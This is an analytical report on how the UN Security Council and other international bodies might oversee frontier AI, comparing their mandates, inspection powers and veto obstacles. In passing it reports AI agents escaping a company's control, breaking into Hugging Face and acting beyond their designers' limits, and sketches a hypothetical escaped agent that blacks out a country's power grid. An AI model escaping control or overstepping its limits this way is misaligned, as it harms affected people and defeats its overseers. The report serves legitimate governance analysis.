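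There are too few regimes to tell which of these conditions caused the successes. The conditions tended to occur together, and states chose which treaties to join. A government that never wanted a bomb will sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with it, which makes the treaty look more effective than it is. A treaty may also have kept some governments from starting weapons programmes, but those cases leave no record.

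A simple count of violations can be a misleading way to judge a weapons treaty. The chemical convention has far stronger inspections than the biological one, yet investigators have confirmed many more chemical than biological attacks since the chemical convention came into force. This does not show that inspections do harm. Armies may find germs less useful than gas because germs act slowly and can infect their own side. Some states may also have secret biological programmes today, and without inspectors other governments would have little chance of finding them.

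## What can the UN Security Council do about AI?

The Security Council can give binding orders to every UN member, and it has sometimes done so on subjects that the UN Charter's drafters did not have in mind in 1945. Under the Charter, it could do the same for AI after a serious enough incident. Winning the vote would be harder, because the United States and China can each veto a decision.

### The Council's powers under the Charter

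Under Article 24 of the Charter, UN members give the Council "primary responsibility" for maintaining international peace and security, and under Article 25 they agree to carry out its decisions. Article 24 is broad enough for the Council to debate almost anything related to peace, and so far its work on AI has mostly been debate.

Article 26 of the UN Charter makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, but the Council has never sent members such a plan. Its military advisers were deadlocked within a few years of 1945. Members would also be free to reject any plan they received. Although Article 26 seems a natural basis for controlling a dangerous technology, it is hard to call a general-purpose model an armament when most of its users want help with writing or software.

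Article 34 lets the Council investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to one, to determine whether it is likely to endanger peace. If the Council then finds a threat to the peace under Article 39, it can order binding measures short of force under Article 41. That article lists examples such as cutting off trade and communications with a state, but the Council has not treated the list as complete. In 1993 it used Chapter VII to set up a criminal court for the former Yugoslavia, although the Charter mentions no such court. An order to shut down a data centre or hand over a company's records would arguably be closer to the listed examples than that court was.

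Article 2(7) of the UN Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", which would normally include supervising an AI company. However, the article exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so a finding of a threat to the peace also removes most of the objection about domestic jurisdiction. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and no court routinely reviews the Council's findings, so in practice what counts as one depends on what the Council can agree on.

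A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, which is enough on procedural matters such as whether to hold a meeting. On anything else, a permanent member can defeat the proposal by voting against it, but not by abstaining.

| What the Council might do about AI | Basis | Can one permanent member stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a meeting and question a company | Procedural vote | No |
| Issue a statement in the Council's name | Custom | Yes, and so can any other member, because all fifteen must agree |
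| Order an investigation | Article 34 | Yes, although a party to the dispute is supposed to abstain |
| Order a state to shut down a system or open its records | Articles 39 to 41 | Yes |
| Impose rules on all states | Articles 39 and 41 | Yes |

### How the meaning of "threat to the peace" has widened

In January 1992, at the Council's first meeting of heads of state and government, members declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was a threat to international peace and security, even if nobody used the weapons or planned to. Their statement also named economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability as possible threats. Because it was a statement and not a resolution, it wasn't binding, but later resolutions built on it.

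The Council went much further after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Resolution 1373, adopted 17 days later, treated any act of international terrorism as a threat to the peace. It ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them shelter. Earlier binding measures had mostly dealt with a particular country or conflict, but these applied to every state and had no end date. They were much like the terms of a treaty, except that states had not been asked to sign. The Council did not define terrorism, which let some governments use the resolution to justify measures against their domestic opponents.

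In September 2014 the Council adopted Resolution 2177, which called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. About 130 states co-sponsored it. Nobody had caused the outbreak deliberately, but it was overwhelming Liberia and Sierra Leone, which had recently come out of civil wars. Without invoking Chapter VII, the Council asked other states to send help and to lift travel restrictions that were isolating the region. The case suggests that the Council could treat a loss of control over an AI system as a threat to the peace, even if nobody had intended harm.

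In December 2021, Russia vetoed a draft resolution on climate change written by Ireland and Niger. The draft called for the Council to take account of climate risks throughout its work on preventing conflict and asked the Secretary-General for a report, but it would not have required anyone to cut emissions. Twelve members voted for it and 113 states co-sponsored it, while India voted against and China abstained. Russia objected to a general link between climate and security, and India said the subject belonged in the UN climate negotiations, where all states take part.

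Climate change will probably do more harm than that Ebola outbreak did, so the size of the danger does not explain the different results. The Ebola resolution dealt with one emergency, and the governments affected wanted help. The climate draft was open-ended, and its opponents feared it would lead the Council into economic policy. A resolution on one disastrous AI incident would resemble the Ebola resolution, while a resolution on the risks of frontier AI in general would face much the same objections as the climate draft.

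### Resolution 1540 as a model

The closest precedent for binding rules on AI is Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously under Chapter VII in April 2004, shortly after investigators exposed Abdul Qadeer Khan's private trade in nuclear technology. Existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons mainly bound governments, and the Council wanted to close the gap this left for private sellers and terrorists. AI raises a similar problem, since companies build most of the systems and criminals may misuse them.

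The Council ordered states not to support any non-state actor that tries to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring, moving or using such weapons, or from helping or financing anyone who does. They must control the materials involved by accounting for them, guarding them, policing borders and licensing exports. Each state chooses how to write these laws, and its own regulators put them into practice.

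A committee of the Council's members monitors what states do, with help from a small group of experts. States were supposed to send a first report within six months. Two years later about sixty had not done so, though more than 180 have now reported at least once. The experts record each country's laws in a long table that shows where there are gaps, but it is harder to establish whether anyone enforces those laws. The committee puts states that need help in touch with others that offer it. It does not inspect factories or laboratories, and it has no power to punish a state for a poor report.

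Several governments objected to the resolution before the vote. India warned that if the Council made general laws under Chapter VII, it would upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. A state can normally refuse a treaty, or negotiate its terms and then put it to its parliament, but here the Council's fifteen members were writing criminal law for 191 states. Pakistan, then an elected member, said that a Council in which five nuclear-armed states hold a veto was the wrong body to oversee the spread of nuclear weapons, though it eventually voted for the resolution.

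Supporters replied that a treaty would take years and that the states most useful to smugglers might never join it. As a concession to doubters, the resolution leaves states' rights and duties under existing treaties unchanged, and its sponsors gave assurances that failure to comply would not automatically lead to sanctions. These answers are fair for an urgent, narrow danger but would be weaker for a law covering all of AI, which would affect far more of each country's economy.

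Resolution 1540 already applies to some misuse of AI. It requires every state to prohibit groups from making biological weapons, with or without a chatbot's help. It also requires states to control exports of technology on their national control lists, so a government could add a dangerous model to its list. But the American order of June 2026 showed how poorly export law fits a service that sends answers abroad while the model stays in the country. The resolution also does not address loss of control, where no one is trying to obtain a weapon.

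### France's case for Council action

In September 2026, France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it spreads dual-use expertise. The Council has already accepted that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatens peace. If AI spreads the knowledge needed to make these weapons, it is part of that existing threat, and the Council does not have to recognise a new one.

Britain had made a similar argument in 2024, but with a more modest conclusion. In a statement to the Council, *The UK is committed to ensuring that technological progress serves as a force for peace*, the British delegate reasoned that because many technologies are dual-use, the Council should promote ways of governing them at national, regional and international level. The Council can do this without making a finding under Article 39.

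The French argument depends on how much AI helps people make weapons. The evidence is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, but the Council has never treated hacking tools as it treats nuclear or biological weapons. The argument could also apply to chemistry degrees, which spread dual-use expertise too, so France would need to show that AI adds a good deal to what people can already learn from textbooks and the internet.

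In the incidents that led France to call the meeting, nobody had used the models to obtain forbidden knowledge. In the essay that Puel published, Barrot stresses that the models acted outside the limits their designers had set, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to make them more secure. This argument about loss of control needs a separate legal basis, and the Ebola resolution would probably serve better than the precedents on weapons.

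According to 尚 and 谭, Barrot, who chaired the meeting, said that AI's abilities should grow no faster than people's capacity to understand, assess and control the risks, and urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. He did not say that the Council had to be that mechanism. FrenchWeb's *À l’ONU, les patrons de l’IA prennent place à la table* (2026) reports that Greece wanted the Council to examine what AI means for peace without taking over from the bodies that write technical rules. Denmark called for global governance and regulation of the big technology companies. Britain insisted that governments could not subcontract the protection of their citizens to private firms, and wanted to see what developers were actually doing.

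Three of these European governments had been more cautious nine months earlier. On 31 December 2025, France, Denmark and Greece joined a statement by Slovenia that AI could affect the Council's work and that the use of AI must comply with international law. The Stimson Center notes that the statement took no position on how to govern AI. It attributes the statement's careful wording to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

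### What Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue asked for

The four briefers spoke as invited experts and had no part in the Council's decisions. Yoshua Bengio made the most demanding requests. According to FrenchWeb, he wanted independent evaluations, a requirement for official permission for the most advanced systems, and legal liability for their developers. According to Xinhua, he also asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

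Bengio rejected the companies' defence that competition forces them to hurry. "The race is not a law of nature," he told the Council (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He added that the companies had said they would slow down if they could, and that they are able to. Any one company can slow down, but if it does so alone, it may lose its lead to a less careful rival.

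Sam Altman of OpenAI denied that the race had trapped his company. He said OpenAI had slowed some work before and could do so again. He asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are, and for quick and accurate ways to report and classify incidents. He also wanted secure channels for governments, technical experts and the operators of power grids and similar systems to warn one another of new weaknesses. He said the standards should not entrench established companies, which is a real danger when those companies help write them.

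Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess frontier AI and verify one another's commitments. His third proposal was for global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, along with a system for notifying other states of incidents that matter for global security. He offered outside evaluators at Anthropic the kind of access that a food inspector has. FrenchWeb points out that he did not say who would appoint them, what they could see or who could enforce their conclusions.

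Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked for more openness, including a duty to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. These would help other companies recognise a similar attack, though attackers might also learn from them and they might expose trade secrets. He warned against science-fiction imagery and said that the greatest danger was an imbalance of powerful AI between attackers and defenders, or between a few countries and the rest.

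Delangue had a practical reason to worry about that imbalance. He told the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model in its defence because comparable American models were more restricted, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). If the Council ordered states to restrict models that are good at hacking, some defenders might lose access to them along with the attackers.

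Hardly any of these requests requires the Council's special powers. States could agree on testing standards or a reporting system in the General Assembly, in a technical body or among themselves, and licensing is a job for national regulators. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons is the easiest to turn into a Council resolution, but Resolution 1540 already covers most of the part that concerns terrorists and criminals. The Council could help most when a state refuses to report an incident or to let anyone inspect its companies. Such a refusal would matter most if it came from the United States or China.

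### The five gaps

The Center on International Cooperation published *Aware but Unwired* two weeks before the meeting and found five practical gaps in how the Council deals with AI:

1. The Council has no regular source of technical advice on AI risks.
2. It does not consistently consider AI in its work on particular countries.
3. Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm done with AI.
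4. It has not worked out when AI might amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39.
5. It lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation, peacekeeping and the monitoring of sanctions.

Since the permanent members would not agree on a new body for AI, the centre argues for adapting the tools the Council already has. It suggests regular briefings on AI, more attention to AI in reports on individual countries, and more use of expert panels to track violations that involve technology. It also wants the Council to clarify how AI relates to Article 39.

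This advice is sensible for AI used in wars the Council already monitors. For example, if a militia under sanctions buys targeting software, the sanctions panel can trace the seller and the Council can add that company to the sanctions list, without anyone having to agree on what frontier AI is. The informal expert group that Latvia proposed in September, which met in November, also partly closes the first gap.

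Adapting the Council's existing tools would help less with loss of control. OpenAI's agents escaped in a country that is at peace, that no sanctions panel monitors, and that will not let the Council add it to its list of crises. Expert panels also need the permanent members' support, as Russia showed when it ended the panel on North Korea.

Trying to settle the meaning of Article 39 in advance may be a mistake. A definition would tell states and companies what to expect, but negotiating one would invite the objections that blocked the climate draft, and a narrow definition could limit what the Council can do later. The Council called Ebola a threat to peace without first agreeing on a general rule for epidemics.

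### An incident to which no permanent member objects

Suppose a company in state D loses control of an AI agent during a test. The agent spreads to rented servers in several countries and shuts down the power grid of state V for a week in winter. Several hundred people die. D is not a permanent member of the Security Council or a close ally of one, and its government denies that the company was responsible.

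V could ask for a meeting the same day, and nine votes would be enough to hold it. The Council could then order an investigation. It has no engineers of its own, so it would have to borrow them from national bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and perhaps from rival companies. They would need the agent's records and the trained model. If D refused to hand these over, the Council could find that the situation threatened the peace and order D to comply, without first proving that anyone meant to cause the blackout.

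The Council could also order D to make the company stop the agent and preserve the evidence, and order every other state to shut down copies on its territory. Police and regulators would have to find the servers and switch them off, and some countries would do this much faster than others. If D still refused, the Council could impose sanctions, such as a ban on selling it advanced chips or a freeze on the company's money abroad.

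The Council can move quickly when its members agree. It imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait in 1990. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within days of getting back online, so even a fast Council would probably act too late to prevent the damage. It would be more useful against a government that was hiding evidence or leaving the system running.

Some months later, the Council might want general rules to prevent a repeat. A resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 could order all states to make their developers isolate dangerous tests, keep records of what their AI agents do, and report serious incidents to the countries affected within, say, three days. A committee would collect national reports and help states that lacked expertise.

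Such a resolution would be harder to write than Resolution 1540. In 2004 the Council could specify which materials it meant by referring to existing treaties and control lists. But states have not agreed on what counts as an AI incident, and any list of frontier models would be out of date within months. Resolution 1540 also targets people whom almost every government wants to stop. Governments want their AI companies to succeed, so many would be tempted to pass the required law but enforce it weakly, which a committee that reads reports would have trouble detecting.

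### A developer based in a permanent member

If the company is American or Chinese, V could still get a meeting, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. France's September meeting did not need American agreement to go ahead. V could describe the blackout in public and ask for the company's chief executive to appear. But the company's home government could veto an investigation, an order to hand over records, sanctions or a new set of rules.

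Article 27(3) of the Charter provides a partial remedy. It requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on measures under Chapter VI, such as an investigation. The rule does not apply to binding measures under Chapter VII, and states have mostly ignored it for decades. The developer's government could also claim that V's dispute is with a private company.

A permanent member might cooperate at first and use its veto later. In July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Four days later the Council unanimously demanded safe access to the crash site for investigators, with Russia voting in favour. By the following summer the evidence pointed towards Russia, which vetoed a proposal for an international court to try the suspects. Washington or Beijing could easily act the same way after an AI incident,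 accepting a call for cooperation in the first week, when refusing would look like an admission of guilt, and blocking any later step that assigned blame or gave foreigners access to a frontier model.

Other institutions pursued the MH17 case without the Council. A Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in 2022, and the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization found Russia responsible in 2025. The investigators had wreckage, intercepted phone calls and photographs. After an AI incident, most of the evidence would be on the company's computers, and outsiders might never see it without help from the company's government.

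The General Assembly can put some pressure on a state that uses its veto. Since 2022 it has met to discuss every veto, normally within ten working days. Under a procedure dating from 1950, it can also recommend collective measures when a veto prevents the Council from acting, but states are free to ignore the recommendation. According to a United Nations transcript, Barrot raised a French-Mexican initiative on the veto as France began its September presidency. The initiative asks permanent members to refrain voluntarily from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity, so it would not cover an accident in an AI laboratory.

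The veto would be less of an obstacle to Council action against misuse by terrorists or criminals. All five permanent members voted for Resolutions 1373 and 1540 because they shared an enemy and the new duties added little to the laws they already had. They might well also support a resolution against AI-assisted biological weapons. But rules on how companies test their models would fall mostly on the United States and China, which need the Council least because they can already regulate their own developers.

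If the Council could not act, V would have to rely on its own courts, its power to bar the company from its market, and whatever information the developer's government chose to share. A small state would probably have to accept that, but a stronger one might retaliate if it thought the blackout was deliberate.

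## Which other existing bodies could oversee AI?

If a veto blocks action on AI in the Security Council, states can still work through other bodies, several of which already deal with AI. None of them could have given state V everything it needed after its blackout. Some have good scientists but no authority over companies. The IAEA and the OPCW have inspectors, but only for nuclear material and chemicals.

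A body's usefulness would depend on six things. Its legal mandate has to cover the danger in question, and its members should include the United States and China. It needs technical staff who understand frontier AI, a right to inspect companies or data centres, and some means of enforcement. It also has to act quickly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites research that found the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become roughly three to eight times longer between annual conferences.

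Few tasks require all six. A panel that reviews research does not need inspectors, and a forum for negotiation needs the right members more than it needs engineers. A body that verifies companies' claims needs nearly all six.

### Shared evidence

Governments that disagree about what AI can do will struggle to agree on rules for it. The General Assembly set up the scientific panel in August 2025 to give them a common starting point. In February 2026 it appointed the 40 members for three-year terms. The United States was one of only two countries to vote against. Two members are American, two are Chinese and one is Russian, but all members serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate.

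The panel first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. It reviews existing research and does not tell governments what to do. It found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and it warned governments that by the time they have clear evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act. Members do not have to endorse every point, but American and Chinese scientists supported the report as a whole. Their governments would probably not have agreed on such a text. According to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, including those whose countries do not develop AI.

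The panel also reacted quickly to the Hugging Face incident by UN standards, publishing its brief two months after OpenAI came forward. But it has no right to see companies' records, so if OpenAI had kept quiet, the panel might have known about a break-in at Hugging Face without knowing that AI agents were responsible. Its resources are modest. A UN office coordinates the secretariat, other UN agencies lend staff, and Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, contribute money or in-kind help.

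The International AI Safety Report, produced outside the UN, covers some of the same subjects. Countries including the United States and China commissioned the series at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser.

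Bengio leads both the Safety Report and the UN panel, so their work overlaps somewhat. The Safety Report concentrates on general-purpose AI and its risks, while the panel also has to cover farming, education and culture, which matter more to many UN members than loss of control does. A government that wants a detailed account of frontier AI is likely to find the Safety Report more useful, but the panel has a better claim to speak to the whole UN. Having two reports also offers some protection if a large country turns against one.

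### Negotiation

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly UN meeting at which every member state can discuss rules for AI. The General Assembly launched it on 25 September 2025 (Klare, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, 2025). The United States and China can both take part because they belong to the UN, but the United States appears not to want the Dialogue to produce much. The day before the launch, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI.

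The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Guterres used the session to announce a child safety pledge, a network for building AI skills, an AI fund and a scheme for openness about AI's environmental effects. They see the Dialogue and the panel as signs of growing agreement on an approach to AI based on human rights. They may be right, but none of the four initiatives deals with loss of control or how companies test dangerous models.

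The session's timing shows why speed is a problem. OpenAI's agents had crashed one of the company's servers two days before the session opened and were back on the internet the day after it closed. The delegates could not have known this. Their next session is in New York in May 2027, ten months after the attack on Hugging Face.

Xinhua reports that Guterres sees the Dialogue and the panel as the way to reach the common baselines for frontier AI that he called for in November. The Dialogue would be a reasonable place to settle what counts as an AI incident, because a definition needs wide support more than it needs inspectors. But the Dialogue meets for only two days a year, which leaves time for little more than speeches, so a working group would have to meet between sessions and bring it a draft.

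The resolution that created the Dialogue and the panel also limits both to non-military uses of AI. This probably made the resolution easier to pass, but two of the UN's newest AI bodies now have to leave out some of the uses most likely to start a war.

### Military AI

The main talks on military AI take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members, including the United States, China and Russia. It restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately, and members add rules for particular weapons in separate protocols. The Swiss Mission in Geneva's *Disarmament and non-proliferation* lists five protocols, on undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. The 1995 laser protocol is an encouraging precedent because states banned the weapon before armies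 used it widely.

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Members have discussed them for more than a decade, and some armies have started using them before those discussions have ended. Klare reports that Pakistan's defence minister described his country's conflict with India in May 2025 as the first in which one nuclear-armed state used autonomous weapons against another.

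By 2026 an expert group on autonomous weapons had to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. The group adopted its final report in September, and supporters of a treaty then pressed for negotiations. On 29 October, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Nine states abstained, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

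That majority was not enough at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November, where any single member could block a decision. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the text was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday night, supporters accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" in place of "protocol". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still included negotiations and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, states would only "elaborate" an instrument, and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions.

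The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write this instrument. Its members will wait until the drafting is over to decide whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia argued that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary rules. Russia has a point, since those laws forbid attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, however the attacker chooses the target. Most governments at the conference replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting.

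The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the failure to start negotiations. The new mandate goes only slightly further than the old one, because the group may now write an instrument and not only elements of one. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed to talk for a fourteenth year (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

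Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out much of military AI. It might not cover a system that proposes targets to a human officer, and it would not cover one that sorts missile warnings for a nuclear command. The convention also has no inspectors, and inspection would be hard because a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one.

The General Assembly can only make recommendations about these wider uses. Hickok and colleagues point to two resolutions, 78/241 on autonomous weapons and 79/239 on military AI more generally, in which the Assembly stressed that international law applies to military uses of AI. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The United States and Russia, which have most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against it.

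A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost support from the two leading AI powers. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use. China did not endorse the more detailed document from the 2024 Seoul summit. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not. Armies can still use the summits to compare how they test and supervise AI, since that needs no treaty.

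### Testing

Most governments cannot test a frontier model themselves. The scientific panel found that even many advanced economies lack the expertise, and described the institutions that could provide independent assessments as embryonic. Governments with some of that expertise formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

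In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The new name describes the network's work fairly well. In joint exercises, several institutes give the same model the same tasks and compare their results. A model's score can change a good deal depending on how many attempts it gets or which tools it can use, so governments need common methods before they can rely on one another's tests.

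The network does better than the UN bodies on technical staff and speed. An institute such as Britain's can evaluate a model in weeks and sometimes does so before release. But the network is not based on a treaty, and most of its members can test a closed model only if the company agrees. The EU is an exception because the AI Act lets its AI Office demand information about general-purpose models on the European market and evaluate them. Access also depends on the company's home government, as Britain's institute found when the United States restricted Fable 5.

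China was not a founding member, which limits what the network can do about rivalry between the two leading powers. Inviting it would require care, because a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains sensitive information, as do the results of a hacking test. Tests of whether a model obeys instructions to stop would be safer to share. The American and Chinese governments each have an interest in knowing that the other's systems can be switched off, so the network could start by working with Chinese institutes on these tests alone.

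### Inspection

The IAEA is the obvious candidate to inspect AI because it already has inspectors, laboratories and a route to the Security Council, but its statute confines it to atomic energy. It has no authority over a data centre just because someone trains powerful models there, though it can advise on AI in nuclear power stations or use AI to review its own camera footage.

Extending the IAEA's mandate to AI would require amending its statute. Two-thirds of the members voting at the agency's general conference would have to approve the amendment, and then two-thirds of all members would have to accept it under their own constitutions. In 1999 the conference approved an amendment to enlarge the agency's board, but 25 years later too few members had accepted it for it to take effect. An amendment on AI would be far more controversial. States would also need separate agreements to let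 inspectors in, as they do for nuclear material.

The IAEA would be less prepared to oversee AI than it seems. The United States and China are nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they choose which of their civilian nuclear plants to offer for inspection. The agency has decades of experience inspecting countries such as Japan and Germany, but very little experience making demands on the two countries that matter most for AI. Its staff are mainly nuclear specialists, who would need a lot of help to judge whether a company had reported a training run honestly. A dispute over AI could also damage the agency's nuclear work, at a time when Iran is already keeping inspectors away from its enriched uranium.

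The OPCW is a better model in one respect, because the Chemical Weapons Convention has the same rules for every member. OPCW inspectors have visited chemical plants in both the United States and China. They also know how to check a private company without taking its trade secrets, which any inspector of AI models would have to learn.

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers some misuse of AI. It forbids states to help anyone develop chemical weapons and requires them to pass laws applying the ban to people on their territory, whether or not those people use a chatbot. But inspectors look for chemicals and equipment, not software. In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, set a drug-discovery model to seek out toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and others that looked just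 as deadly. The scientists made none of them, so inspectors would have had no chemicals to find.

The OPCW could study AI tools that design chemicals, and its members could add newly designed chemicals to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, as they did in 2019 with Novichok-type agents. A right to inspect AI companies would require amending the convention. An amendment needs votes in favour from a majority of all members and none against, so any member, including the United States or China, could block it. The amendment would also cover only models that are dangerous because of their chemistry capabilities, and not, for example, a coding agent that escapes from a test.

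The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit is much weaker. Its handful of staff organise meetings and collect the declarations that members send in voluntarily. Members could expand the unit at the 2027 review conference without amending the treaty, and the scientific body they have been discussing could track how AI changes biology. That would be useful and fairly cheap. But the unit has no right to enter a laboratory, let alone an AI company. Members would have to negotiate a new agreement to give it one, and their attempt to do so for laboratories failed in 2001.

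### Standards

AI also needs common technical standards, for example on how to record what an AI agent did. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with 194 member states, has long brought governments and companies together to write technical standards. It could do the same for AI, and it already runs a large annual AI conference in Geneva. But most of its standards are voluntary, and it does not inspect companies to check that they comply.

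The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits the national regulators that apply its safety standards to airlines. In 2015 it warned publicly of serious weaknesses in Thailand's oversight of its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States later lowered Thailand's safety rating. Thailand reformed its regulator and checked its airlines again, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but other countries can bar it from their airports.

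The International Civil Aviation Organization's (ICAO) approach might also work for AI companies that want to sell abroad. Countries could refuse models from any state whose regulator failed an audit. This would work less well against the United States or China, because many countries would not want to give up their products. It would also have little effect on an open-weight model or an escaped agent because, unlike an airliner, neither needs permission to enter a country. ICAO itself cannot oversee AI because its founding treaty covers only civil aviation.

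### How the bodies compare

| Body | Mandate | United States and China | Technical staff | Right to inspect | Enforcement | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Reviews research on non-military AI | Scientists from both | 40 outside experts | None | None | Yearly reports, with briefs in between |
| International AI Safety Report | Reviews research on general-purpose AI; no treaty | Both attended the founding summit | More than 100 outside experts | None | None | Yearly |
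| Global Dialogue | Discusses non-military AI | Both are UN members; the US opposes central control | Relies on the panel | None | None | Two days a year |
| Autonomous-weapons talks | Draft an instrument by consensus | Both | Experts sent by governments | None | None | Draft due by 2028 |
| Military AI summits | Voluntary principles | Neither signed in 2026 | Experts sent by governments | None | None | Irregular |
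| Network of testing institutes | Shares test methods; no treaty | US a founding member, China not | Strong in a few countries | Mostly by company consent | None of its own | Weeks |
| IAEA | Nuclear material and technology | Both | Strong, but nuclear | Nuclear sites | Report to the Security Council | Fast for nuclear alarms, very slow to amend its statute |
| OPCW | Chemical weapons | Both | Strong, but chemical | Chemical sites | Can suspend a member's rights | Short-notice inspections, very slow to amend the convention |
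| Biological convention's support unit | Helps members run the treaty | Both | A handful | None | None | Members can change its role every few years |
| ITU | Telecommunications and related standards | Both | Strong in communications | None | Little | Often years for a new standard |
| ICAO | Civil aviation | Both | Strong, but in aviation | Audits national regulators | Other countries can restrict flights | Often years for a new standard |

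Existing bodies are well suited to providing shared evidence and, at least among American allies, to testing. The Dialogue could host negotiations on definitions and common baselines if it met more often, and the ITU could write some of the standards. There is also a forum for autonomous weapons, but it cannot produce binding rules unless Russia and the United States change their positions.

No existing body can inspect a frontier developer in any country without the consent of the company or its government. None is responsible for collecting reports of AI incidents from every state and warning the others, although several speakers at the September meeting asked for something like this. The only international measure on AI in nuclear command is a General Assembly resolution that two of the main nuclear powers oppose. A government worried about a rival's secret AI project can take its suspicions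 only to the Security Council, where the rival may have a veto.

### One body or many

AI governance is already spread across many institutions. In September 2026, the Center on International Cooperation saw it advancing at three scales, through coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and UN processes open to everyone. Political scientists call a loose collection of overlapping institutions like this a regime complex.

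There is a good case for keeping AI oversight divided among several bodies, because different tasks need different members. A network of ten can agree on how to test an AI agent more easily than 193 states can, but a network that leaves out most of the world should not decide what counts as a fair share of computing power. Separate bodies also limit the damage when one of them fails. The deadlock over autonomous weapons in November did not stop the scientific panel from working, but it might have if a single organisation had handled both subjects as one package. Even nuclear technology, the usual model for a central agency, has several institutions. The IAEA inspects nuclear material, the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates export controls, and a third body runs a worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear tests.

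States can also negotiate elsewhere when a forum is deadlocked. In 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could agree only on limited restrictions on landmines. Canada invited the states that wanted a full ban to negotiate a separate treaty, which they signed in December 1997. More than 160 countries joined. Løvold argues that supporters of rules on autonomous weapons now have to look outside the convention too.

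The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and after Russia invaded Ukraine, five of Russia's neighbours (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) decided to leave it. A treaty on autonomous weapons that lacked the leading military powers might still make such weapons less acceptable, but countries bordering Russia would have the same reason to leave.

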